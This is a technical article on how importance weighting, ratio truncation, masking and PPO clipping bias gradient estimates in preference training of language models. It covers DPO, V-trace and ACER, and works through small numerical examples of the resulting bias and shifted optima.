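# Bias from importance weighting and truncation in preference gradient estimates

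## Preference training, likelihood ratios and the meaning of bias

Preference training adjusts a language model toward responses that people, or another model standing in for them, judged to be better. It normally follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Much of the mathematics behind preference training assumes that the model being trained generated the responses it learns from, but often an older copy or a different model generated them.

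Importance weighting, the standard correction, multiplies each response's contribution by a likelihood ratio, which is the response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under whatever produced it. The correction is right on average when the ratios are exact, but a few ratios can be enormous, so practitioners cap them or discard the text that carries them. Either choice biases the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters.

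### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it puts a probability on every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses, with parameters $\theta$. The trained policy $\pi_\theta$ is the one whose parameters are changing. The sampling policy $\mu$ produced the training responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, and training penalizes departure from it. Sometimes one model serves as both sampling and reference policy, but the two have different roles in the formulas.

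A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a judge preferred; $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model connects such labels to numerical scores. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the better response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Developers fit a reward model by choosing the rewards that make the observed labels most probable.

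The usual objective then trades reward against distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. It is included because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Both averages are over responses from the policy being trained, so it matters where the responses in the data came from.

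This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned into a training method (DPO). The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta=1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7; at $\beta=0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Two responses to one prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels from the Bradley-Terry difference, and no separate reward model is needed:

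$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big),\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, $m$. The gradient from each pair raises the likelihood of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaled by the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This factor is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues call it an importance weight, but it does not correct for a mismatch between policies. The ratios inside the loss do not either, because they compare the trained policy with the reference policy. The formula averages over the pairs in the dataset and does not include the policy that sampled them.

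### The policy gradient and the importance-sampling identity

Methods that train on a reward directly need the gradient of $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$, with the prompt left out to keep the notation short. Written as a sum, $J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

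This is the policy gradient. The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, called the score of the response $y$, points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable. We estimate the gradient by sampling responses, multiplying each score by its reward, and averaging.

The score $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero under the trained policy, because $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0$. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the reward therefore doesn't change the average gradient, and it often reduces the variance of the estimate. The difference $A=R-b$ is the advantage. If $R$ includes the KL penalty $-\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, it also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this adds to the gradient is $-\beta$ times the average score, which is zero.

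Now suppose the responses come from $\mu$. For any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\rho(y)f(y)],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

With $f=A\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, this becomes $\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is an exact correction. The response-level ratio $\rho$ is the product of the token-level ratios, though most systems weight tokens separately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) derives the weight for a preference pair, which is the product of the two responses' ratios. The judge's label probability cancels because it doesn't depend on which model wrote the text.

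The identity requires coverage, meaning that $\mu(y)$ must be positive wherever $\pi_\theta(y)$ is. Ackermann and colleagues note that language models with an ordinary softmax output meet this condition because they give every response some probability, and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point for single tokens. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that both policies give positive probability to exactly the same responses, which is more than the identity requires. Generation settings that discard all but the most likely tokens can break coverage.

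Formal coverage is also a weak guarantee. A response with a one-in-a-billion chance under $\mu$ counts as covered, but a dataset of ordinary size will almost certainly lack it, and if it does appear, its ratio may be huge. Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, warns that the standard unbiased estimate can have infinite variance when the sampling distribution has the wrong tails. With finitely many possible responses the variance is finite, but it can still be too large for the estimate to be useful.

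### How the wrong distribution gets in

Generating text is slow, so training systems make several updates on each batch. Lambert gives one to four gradient steps per batch as common practice, while *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (Xie, Boluki and colleagues, 2026) takes up to 32 in experiments on mathematics and code. At the first step, the trained policy still matches the copy that wrote the batch, so every ratio is 1. After that, the two policies diverge. Many systems also generate and train at the same time, so the responses they train on come from a policy that is a few updates old. *s$^3$* (2026), which trains groups of cooperating agents, accepts a lag of up to four updates.

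Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public preference datasets instead of collecting new judgments, but the model that wrote those responses may be unavailable. In that case, they build a stand-in reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This supplies the denominator DPO needs but doesn't recover the true sampling probabilities, so the exact likelihood ratio can't be computed. Even when the reference policy did write the pairs, the trained policy moves away from the distribution that produced them as training goes on.

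The last source is engine mismatch, in which fast generation software and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. Some of the mismatch comes from lowering precision to save resources. For example, *s$^3$* uses 8-bit weights for part of its generation but 16-bit arithmetic in training. Some comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2$ equals 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ equals 2. Lambert notes that if a system takes the old policy's probabilities from the generation software's logs, the ratios differ from 1 even before the first training step.

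Three common devices keep ratios from dominating an update:

- Truncation replaces every ratio above a cap $c$ by the cap, so the weight becomes $\min(\rho,c)$.
- Masking gives zero weight to tokens or responses whose ratio falls outside a permitted range.
- PPO clipping, the rule of Proximal Policy Optimization, removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the direction the reward favors.

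The literature often uses "clipping" for all of them, although they differ. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposes an objective in which each token contributes $\min(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A)$, typically with $\epsilon=0.2$. A token with ratio 1.3 and a positive advantage then gets no gradient. If its advantage is negative, it keeps its full weight of 1.3, because the policy has moved in the wrong direction and the update should be able to reverse that. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping limits the incentive to move but doesn't limit the ratio itself.

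### Three things called bias

In the ordinary statistical sense, the bias of a gradient estimate $\hat g$ computed from a random batch is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]-\nabla J$, the difference between its average and the true gradient. Its variance measures how widely it scatters around that average. Marek and Ryabinin isolate such a bias by making the reward constant, so that there is nothing to learn.

If a policy has two possible responses, A and B, and one parameter $\theta$, with $\pi_\theta(A)=\sigma(\theta)=0.5$, the scores are $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If every response earns a reward of 1 and the sampling policy produces A 60% of the time, the uncorrected gradient averages $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times0.5=0.1$, and training makes A more likely only because the sampling policy samples it more often. Weighting by the likelihood ratios, $5/6$ for A and $5/4$ for B, makes the average zero. Capping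 the ratios at 1 would leave half the error, 0.05.

A different problem is that training can end up in the wrong place. Ackermann and colleagues consider a reward model that can't represent human preferences perfectly. Fitting it sacrifices accuracy elsewhere for accuracy on the responses in its dataset, which the fine-tuned starting model generated. Once the trained policy generates different responses, a different tradeoff would be better. More data of the old kind never closes this gap, so statisticians would call the estimate inconsistent. This can happen even if every gradient step is unbiased for the loss as written, because that loss has the wrong minimum.

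Sometimes the wrong target is a choice. Xie and colleagues drop the ratio altogether and maximize $J_{\text{RF}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[A(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, a surrogate objective, meaning a function that the algorithm follows in place of the one its designers care about. Leaving engine mismatch aside, the difference between the two gradients is

$$\nabla J-\nabla J_{\text{RF}}=\sum_y\big(\pi_\theta(y)-\mu(y)\big)A(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

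which vanishes when the policies agree and can grow as they part. So the same estimate is unbiased for $J_{\text{RF}}$ and biased for $J$. To call a gradient biased without naming the target says very little.

### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

The mean squared error of a gradient estimate combines both kinds of error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-\nabla J\|^2=\|\text{bias}\|^2+\text{variance}.$$

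Keep the two-response policy at 50/50, but now let A earn 1 and B earn 0, and let the sampling policy produce A only 5% of the time. The true gradient is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The ratio for A is 10, so each sampled response contributes 5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. That is right on average and wildly noisy. Truncation shrinks the rare large contribution:

| Cap on the ratio | Bias | Mean squared error, 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
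|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.119 | 0.0119 | 0.0012 |
| 8 | −0.05 | 0.079 | 0.0101 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.045 | 0.0405 | 0.0400 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.063 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

A cap of 8 lowers the error by about a third with 10 responses and still helps slightly with 100. Past roughly 170 responses, the unbiased estimate has the lower error, because a bigger batch reduces variance but not bias. This fits the statistical literature. Ionides showed that truncating large weights can reduce mean squared error, and *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025), which is about medical trials, says moderate truncation should help most in small samples.

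The bottom row shows that a gradient estimate can have a low mean squared error and still be useless for training. Its cap is zero, which *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) describes as one extreme of the trade-off, where the estimate is always zero. With 10 responses, this estimate has a lower mean squared error than the unbiased one, but a model trained with it would never change.

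Training also takes many steps. If the gradient stays roughly the same for a hundred steps of 10 responses each, the noise partly cancels but the bias does not, and the average error over those steps is the one in the 1,000-response column. Error measured on single batches therefore tends to make biased estimates look better than they are.

Xie and colleagues measured such errors during a language model's training on checkable rewards, not human preferences. After 16 or more updates on one batch, the gradient with token-level ratios had up to 2.5 times the mean squared error of their ratio-free gradient. In one of their two test runs, however, the gradient with ratios had the lower error at four to eight updates. Where the ratio-free gradient had its largest advantage, the variances were similar and the gradient with ratios had the larger measured bias, so the advantage didn't come from accepting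 bias to reduce variance.

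## What a truncated likelihood ratio makes training optimize

Capping a likelihood ratio shifts the average gradient by an amount that a simple formula gives, and many training steps on the shifted gradient can lead to a different policy. Both effects are easiest to work out when a whole response is treated as one choice with a single ratio. Long responses, whose ratios are products over many tokens, add further problems.

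### The probability mass that a cap removes

Suppose the responses come from $\mu$ and each gets the weight $\min(\rho,c)$. Because $\mu\min(\pi_\theta/\mu,\,c)=\min(\pi_\theta,\,c\mu)$, the weighted average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(\rho,c)\,R\big]=\sum_y\min\big(\pi_\theta(y),\,c\mu(y)\big)R(y).$$

The exact answer is $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. Subtracting it leaves the bias,

$$-\sum_y\big(\pi_\theta(y)-c\mu(y)\big)_+R(y),$$

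where $(z)_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The bracket is the part of a response's probability that lies beyond $c$ times its sampling probability. Truncation removes that mass, and the estimate loses the mass times the reward. For the gradient, the same subtraction gives a bias of

$$-\sum_y\big(\pi_\theta(y)-c\mu(y)\big)_+A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

Only responses that the trained policy gives more than $c$ times as often as the sampling policy contribute to this sum. If training is working, many of those will be good responses, as in the following example with a cap of 2:

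| Response | Sampling probability | Trained probability | Reward | Ratio | Capped weight | Mass lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fair | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0.3 |

The trained policy's average reward is 0.65. The capped estimate is 0.35, because the cap removes a mass of 0.3 from the good response, which has a reward of 1.

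Suppose the policy has one logit per response, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The true gradient for each logit is the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the bad, fair and good responses, the true gradient is $(-0.13,\,-0.045,\,0.175)$ and the truncated gradient is $(-0.07,\,0.045,\,0.025)$. Truncation flips the sign for the fair response because its reward of 0.5 is below the true average of 0.65 but above the capped estimate of 0.35, so the update raises a logit that it should lower. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.59, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

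A baseline removes most of this bias. With exact ratios it affects only the variance, but with capped ratios it also changes the average gradient, because the lost mass multiplies $R-b$ instead of $R$. A baseline of 0.65 reduces the bias to 35% of its original size. The truncated gradient becomes $(-0.109,\,-0.0135,\,0.1225)$, with all signs correct and a cosine similarity of 0.99.

That baseline is the average reward under the trained policy, but the samples come from a different policy, and their unweighted average reward is 0.25. Using 0.25 as the baseline gives a cosine similarity of 0.87 and leaves the fair response with the wrong sign.

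### Fixed weights and weights that move with training

A cap has different consequences depending on whether the weights stay fixed. Suppose the target policy $\pi$ is fixed and we calculate the weights once, for instance to evaluate that policy from old data or to reweight a dataset before fitting a model to it. Up to an overall factor, the capped weights then turn samples from $\mu$ into samples from

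$$\pi_c(y)=\frac{\min\big(\pi(y),\,c\mu(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\min\big(\pi(y'),\,c\mu(y')\big)}.$$

In the example, this distribution gives the bad, fair and good responses probabilities of 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. More data does not change these probabilities. The distribution equals $\pi$ when the cap is very large and $\mu$ when the cap is close to zero.

In policy training the numerator of the ratio changes at every update. Training software usually detaches the weight, meaning that it treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, and then recalculates it at the next step. The updates still follow the gradient of a definite function, which we can find by integration. Write $u=\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$. Since $\mu$ is fixed, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla u/u$, so a detached weight $w(u)$ produces the same gradient as a function $\varphi(u)$ with slope

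$$\varphi'(u)=\frac{w(u)}{u}.$$

With $w(u)=\min(u,c)$, the slope is 1 up to the cap and $c/u$ beyond it, and integrating gives

$$\varphi_c(u)=\begin{cases}u & u\le c\\[2pt] c\,\big(1+\ln(u/c)\big) & u>c.\end{cases}$$

Training with a detached, truncated ratio maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\varphi_c(u)]$ as long as the samples and advantages stay fixed. Beyond the cap, a response's contribution grows only with the logarithm of its probability.

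The same method gives the surrogate for other rules. The last three columns show the weight that each one puts on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, before multiplication by the advantage, with $c=2$ and $\epsilon=0.2$:

| Rule | Function of $u$ that multiplies $A$ | Weight at $u=0.5$ | At $u=1$ | At $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weighting | $u$ | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Truncation | $u$, then $c(1+\ln(u/c))$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
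| Masking above the cap | $u$, then flat | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| No ratio | $\ln u$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO clipping, $A>0$ | $\min(u,\,1+\epsilon)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO clipping, $A<0$ | $\max(u,\,1-\epsilon)$ | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Every rule gives a weight of 1 at $u=1$, so they all agree on the first step after fresh sampling. Schulman and colleagues note this for the clipped and unclipped objectives, which match to first order around the old policy. Truncation lies between exact weighting and using no ratio. If the cap is below every ratio, each response gets the same weight $c$, and the gradient is $c$ times the ratio-free one.

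Truncating the weight requires detaching $\min(u,c)$ from the gradient computation. If the software differentiates through it instead, a response past the cap has zero gradient, so the code masks the response even though it appears to truncate its weight.

### What PPO clipping does to the gradient

Written out region by region, as Lambert does, PPO's gradient for one sample is

$$\begin{cases}0 & A>0,\ u\ge1+\epsilon\\ 0 & A<0,\ u\le1-\epsilon\\ u\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

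*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the objective is conservative because of this asymmetry. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for $\epsilon$. PPO differs most from truncation when a bad response has become much more likely than it was under the sampling policy. If the response is now five times as likely, PPO pushes it down with a weight of 5, while truncation at 2 uses a weight of only 2, which weakens the correction where the policy has gone most wrong.

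In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping the ratio without taking the minimum. This removes the gradient whenever the ratio is above or below the clipping range, whatever the sign of the advantage, and it performed extremely badly.

In experiments with PPO's upper limit set to 1.2, the largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks. A clipped sample has no gradient, but its ratio depends on the same parameters as every other sample's, so an update driven by other samples can push the clipped sample's ratio further out. In a count over a million samples, the condition for this held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task.

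Clipping still helped substantially in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Exact ratios without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3, while the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. They report that reusing samples with no ratio did about as badly as exact ratios without clipping, or worse. In these tests, the objective with the unbiased gradient scored lower than one that deliberately ignores part of that gradient, but simulated robotics tasks differ greatly from training language models on preferences.

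### Where training settles

In the three-response example, with a fixed sampling policy and no baseline, training ends up at the maximum of the surrogate. There, moving a little probability between two responses that both still have positive probability doesn't change the surrogate to first order, so $R\,\varphi_c'(u)$ must be the same for all such responses.

The bad response has zero reward, and its probability falls to 0. The fair response has a slope of 0.5 as long as its ratio is at most 2, which means a probability of at most 0.6. The good response has a slope of 1 until its probability $p$ reaches 0.2, and then a slope of $0.2/p$, which falls to 0.5 at $p=0.4$. Training therefore settles at $(0,\,0.6,\,0.4)$, whereas exact weighting would lead to $(0,\,0,\,1)$. The good response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the average reward rises only from 0.65 to 0.70.

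Dropping the ratio gives the same optimal policy, $(0,\,0.6,\,0.4)$, because the ratio-free surrogate $\sum_y\mu(y)R(y)\ln\pi_\theta(y)$ is maximized when each probability is proportional to $\mu(y)R(y)$. At that policy, both responses with nonzero probability have ratios of at least 2, so truncation gives them equal weights and the ratio no longer has any effect.

*RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) describes a similar outcome in preference alignment, for methods that clip the ratio between the trained and reference policies. Two responses with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ end up with shares $R_1/(R_1+R_2)$ and $R_2/(R_1+R_2)$ of their combined probability, so the policy gives them nearly equal probability when their rewards are close.

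How high would the cap need to be? The good response must still have the steeper slope when its probability reaches 1, which requires $0.1c\ge0.5$, or a cap of at least 5. More generally, with positive rewards and no baseline, the cap must be at least

$$c\ \ge\ \frac{R_{\text{second}}}{R_{\text{best}}\;\mu(y_{\text{best}})}.$$

If the best response has a one-in-a-million chance under the sampling policy and the next-best response has half its reward, the cap has to be 500,000, which is too large to offer much protection against noise.

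Baselines again make a large difference. With a fixed baseline of 0.25, which is the average reward of the samples, training settles at $(0,\,0.4,\,0.6)$. Any fixed baseline above 0.375 and below 1 leads to the correct answer. With a baseline between 0.5 and 1, only the good response has a positive advantage, so the fair one can't compete with it.

Generating a new batch from the current policy also helps, because every ratio returns to 1 (apart from engine mismatch), a cap of 1 or more has no effect, and the next gradient is exact on average. Suppose training in the example runs to $(0,\,0.6,\,0.4)$ with no baseline, and that policy then generates new samples. The good response's slope at probability 1 is then $2\times0.4=0.8$, which exceeds the fair response's 0.5, so the second round reaches $(0,\,0,\,1)$. Progress is slower without a ratio, because each full round only doubles the odds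 of the good response against the fair one, giving it probabilities of 0.40, 0.57 and 0.73 after one, two and three rounds.

If a system takes only a few small steps per batch, it never gets near the maximum of any one surrogate, so it matters much less if that maximum is wrong. The risk is greatest with a fixed dataset, where training can reach the wrong maximum. Drawing new samples helps only if they include the good response.

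### V-trace and its fixed point

Reinforcement-learning researchers studied truncated ratios in detail before truncation became common in language-model training. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained game-playing agents by having many machines gather experience while a central learner updated the policy. The machines' copies of the policy lagged behind the learner's, and a method called V-trace corrected for the lag.

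V-trace learns a value function $V(x)$, the future reward expected from a state $x$. It moves $V(x_s)$ toward the target

$$v_s=V(x_s)+\sum_{t\ge s}\gamma^{t-s}\Big(\prod_{i=s}^{t-1}k_i\Big)w_t\big(r_t+\gamma V(x_{t+1})-V(x_t)\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Both $w_t$ and $k_i$ are truncated ratios for single actions, with separate caps.

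The cap on $w_t$ determines the values that learning converges to, while the cap on $k_i$ affects only the speed and noise of learning. With a single choice, learning stops when $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\min(\rho,c)(R-V)]=0$, which makes $V$ the average reward under $\pi_c$, the distribution proportional to $\min(\pi,c\mu)$. In the three-response example, V-trace would estimate a value of 0.5, but the true value is 0.65. Espeholt and colleagues show that over many steps, V-trace likewise converges to the value of a policy between the sampling policy and the target, if the learner stores a separate value for each state.

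Truncating the likelihood ratio can move the estimate far from the target policy's value. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) gives an example with two policies, one that almost always turns left and one that almost always turns right. When V-trace evaluates one policy on data from the other with the ratio capped at 1, it returns the plain average of the two turns' values, even with infinite data.

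*Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the distance between $\pi_c$ and the target policy. The error vanishes once the cap reaches the largest ratio. The bound is loose. At $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 20,000, but no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the distance is less than 0.005.

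Raising the caps also has a drawback in their analysis, because the noise term grows with the square of the cap on $w_t$. If $\gamma$ times the cap on $k_i$ exceeds 1, the noise term also grows exponentially with the number of steps in the target.

### When the truncated gradient misses the optimum

IMPALA also updates its policy with a truncated, detached weight on $\nabla\log\pi$. Schmitt and colleagues proved that this can fail to find the best action even when the learner knows every action's true value $Q$. Their proof rewrites the truncated average as one over the trained policy:

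$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(\rho,c)\,Q\,\nabla\log\pi\big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\omega\,Q\,\nabla\log\pi\big],\qquad \omega=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{c\mu}{\pi}\Big).$$

Truncation therefore has the same effect as multiplying each action's value by $\omega$, which is below 1 exactly for the actions whose likelihood ratio exceeds the cap. If this changes which action has the highest value, the gradient favors the wrong action.

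In their counterexample, two actions have values of 2 and 5, sampling probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and equal probabilities under the initial policy. With a cap of 1, the factors $\omega$ are 1 and 0.2, so the distorted values are 2 and 1. They conclude that the policy will always choose the first action.

That endpoint depends on $\omega$ staying at its initial value, but $\omega$ rises for the second action as that action becomes less likely. With the surrogate $\varphi_c$, which accounts for this increase, training stops at probabilities of 0.75 for the first action and 0.25 for the second. The proposition still holds, because the optimal policy always chooses the second action. Training lowers the average reward from 3.5 to 2.75.

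The proof leaves out the baseline for simplicity, and the counterexample depends on that omission. V-trace's value estimate for the initial policy is 2.5, which makes the first action's advantage negative and the second's positive. The estimate always lies between 2 and 5, so the advantages keep these signs throughout training, and the policy moves toward the better action.

A baseline doesn't necessarily solve the problem in larger systems. The algorithm that Schmitt and colleagues ran subtracted a learned value, but its performance still dropped sharply on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D environment, when it trained only on stored experience. Errors in the learned values may have contributed.

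The first remedy is to mix in fresh experience from the current policy. For the counterexample, the paper's formula requires more than a quarter of the data to be fresh if both policies visit the state equally often. This threshold again uses the initial $\omega$. The second action's $\omega$ falls further as that action becomes more likely, and keeping the policy at the optimum requires at least a third of the data to be fresh. On DMLab-30, one part fresh to seven parts stored experience was enough for stable training, and training with this mix took less data than training on fresh experience alone.

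Raising the cap didn't work in their tests. When several agents with different settings shared their experience, caps of 2 and 4 still did worse than training without stored experience, and the higher caps hurt performance, presumably because they added variance. Rejecting data from states where the target policy was too far from $\pi_c$ did work. The rule depends on the whole distribution over actions, not on the action taken. Rejecting data based on a single action's ratio would, as they point out, add another bias.

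The three-response example shows how large that bias can be. Masking the good response, whose ratio is 5, removes all of its 0.5 mass, while truncation removes only 0.3. Without a baseline, the masked gradient is $(-0.03,\,0.105,\,-0.075)$. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is −0.47, so it points partly in the opposite direction. A baseline of 0.65 raises the similarity to 0.95, still below the 0.99 for truncation.

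### Choosing the cap and putting the lost mass back

Truncation can lower the mean squared error, as Ionides showed, but the best cap depends on the number of samples. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the variance of the capped reward estimate from $n$ responses is at most $c/n$, because no weight exceeds the cap $c$ and the weights average at most 1. The bias is at most the lost mass, which shrinks as the cap rises. The bias and variance therefore both go to zero if the cap grows with $n$ but more slowly than $n$. For example, a cap of $\sqrt n$ keeps the variance at most $1/\sqrt n$.

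In the three-response example, a cap of 2 gives a lower mean squared error for the average reward than exact weighting does when there are fewer than 20 sampled responses, and a higher one when there are more. A cap equal to the square root of the number of sampled responses would reach 5, the largest ratio, at 25 responses and no longer cause bias.

Another approach is to keep the cap and estimate what it removes. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, did this in an agent called ACER. The lost mass can be written as $\pi\,(\rho-c)_+/\rho$, so an average over the trained policy can restore it:

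$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\min(\rho,c)\,Q\,\nabla\log\pi\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{(\rho-c)_+}{\rho}\,Q\,\nabla\log\pi\Big].$$

The second term is zero unless some ratio exceeds the cap. Its weight is always below 1, so it can't become very large as the original ratio can. For the good response, the weight is $(5-2)/5=0.6$, and multiplying it by the response's probability of 0.5 recovers the 0.3 that truncation removed.

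The identity is exact only if $Q$ is exact, and ACER has to use a learned estimate $\hat Q$ in the second term because the agent never tried those actions in the stored data. The remaining bias is the lost mass times the estimate's error, $Q-\hat Q$, rather than times $Q$ itself. If $\hat Q$ were 0.8 for the good response, whose true value is 1, the bias would be a fifth of what truncation alone causes. Setting $\hat Q$ to the same constant everywhere gives the same bias as a truncated gradient with that constant as its baseline. A baseline is therefore a crude form of ACER's correction, which explains why it helped so much in the example.

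In a game, ACER can sum the correction term over every available action. A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so computing the correction term for whole responses would require sampling new text from the policy being trained and scoring each sample. A system that can do this could use the new samples for an ordinary policy gradient and leave out the old ones.

### When clipping leaves the right answer in place

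Clipping doesn't always move the optimum. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes PPO-Lite, a version of PPO for whole responses. PPO-Lite clips the ratio and penalizes KL divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, so one model serves as both sampling and reference policy until the next batch.

Without clipping, the best policy for a batch is proportional to $\mu\,e^{R/\beta}$. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the ratio of this policy to $\mu$ lies between $e^{-2R_{\max}/\beta}$ and $e^{2R_{\max}/\beta}$. PPO-Lite uses these two numbers as its clipping limits. The clipped objective is never higher than the unclipped one, and the two are equal at the best policy because its ratios are within the limits. The best policy therefore maximizes the clipped objective too.

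With $\beta=R_{\max}$, the setting in their theorem, the permitted range is about 0.14 to 7.4. PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 would have the same guarantee only if $\beta$ were at least 11 times $R_{\max}$, which is a very strong penalty. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the clipping limits and the penalty together. In their analysis, clipping reduces the number of samples needed when ratios are large, but it doesn't make the optimization easier.

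The guarantee holds for raw rewards, but PPO normally uses advantages. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt changes the unclipped objective only by a constant. Huang and colleagues point out that, with clipping, this subtraction can turn a positive reward into a negative advantage. The other clipping limit then applies, and the objective may have a different maximizer.

The three-response example shows such a change, with $\epsilon=0.2$, samples from $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and no KL penalty. With raw rewards, the objective increases with the fair response's probability until its ratio reaches 1.2, so every maximizer gives it a probability of at least 0.36. With a baseline of 0.65, the fair response has a negative advantage, so the lower limit of 0.8 applies and every maximizer gives it a probability of at most 0.24. The policy that always gives the good response is a maximizer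 only with the baseline.

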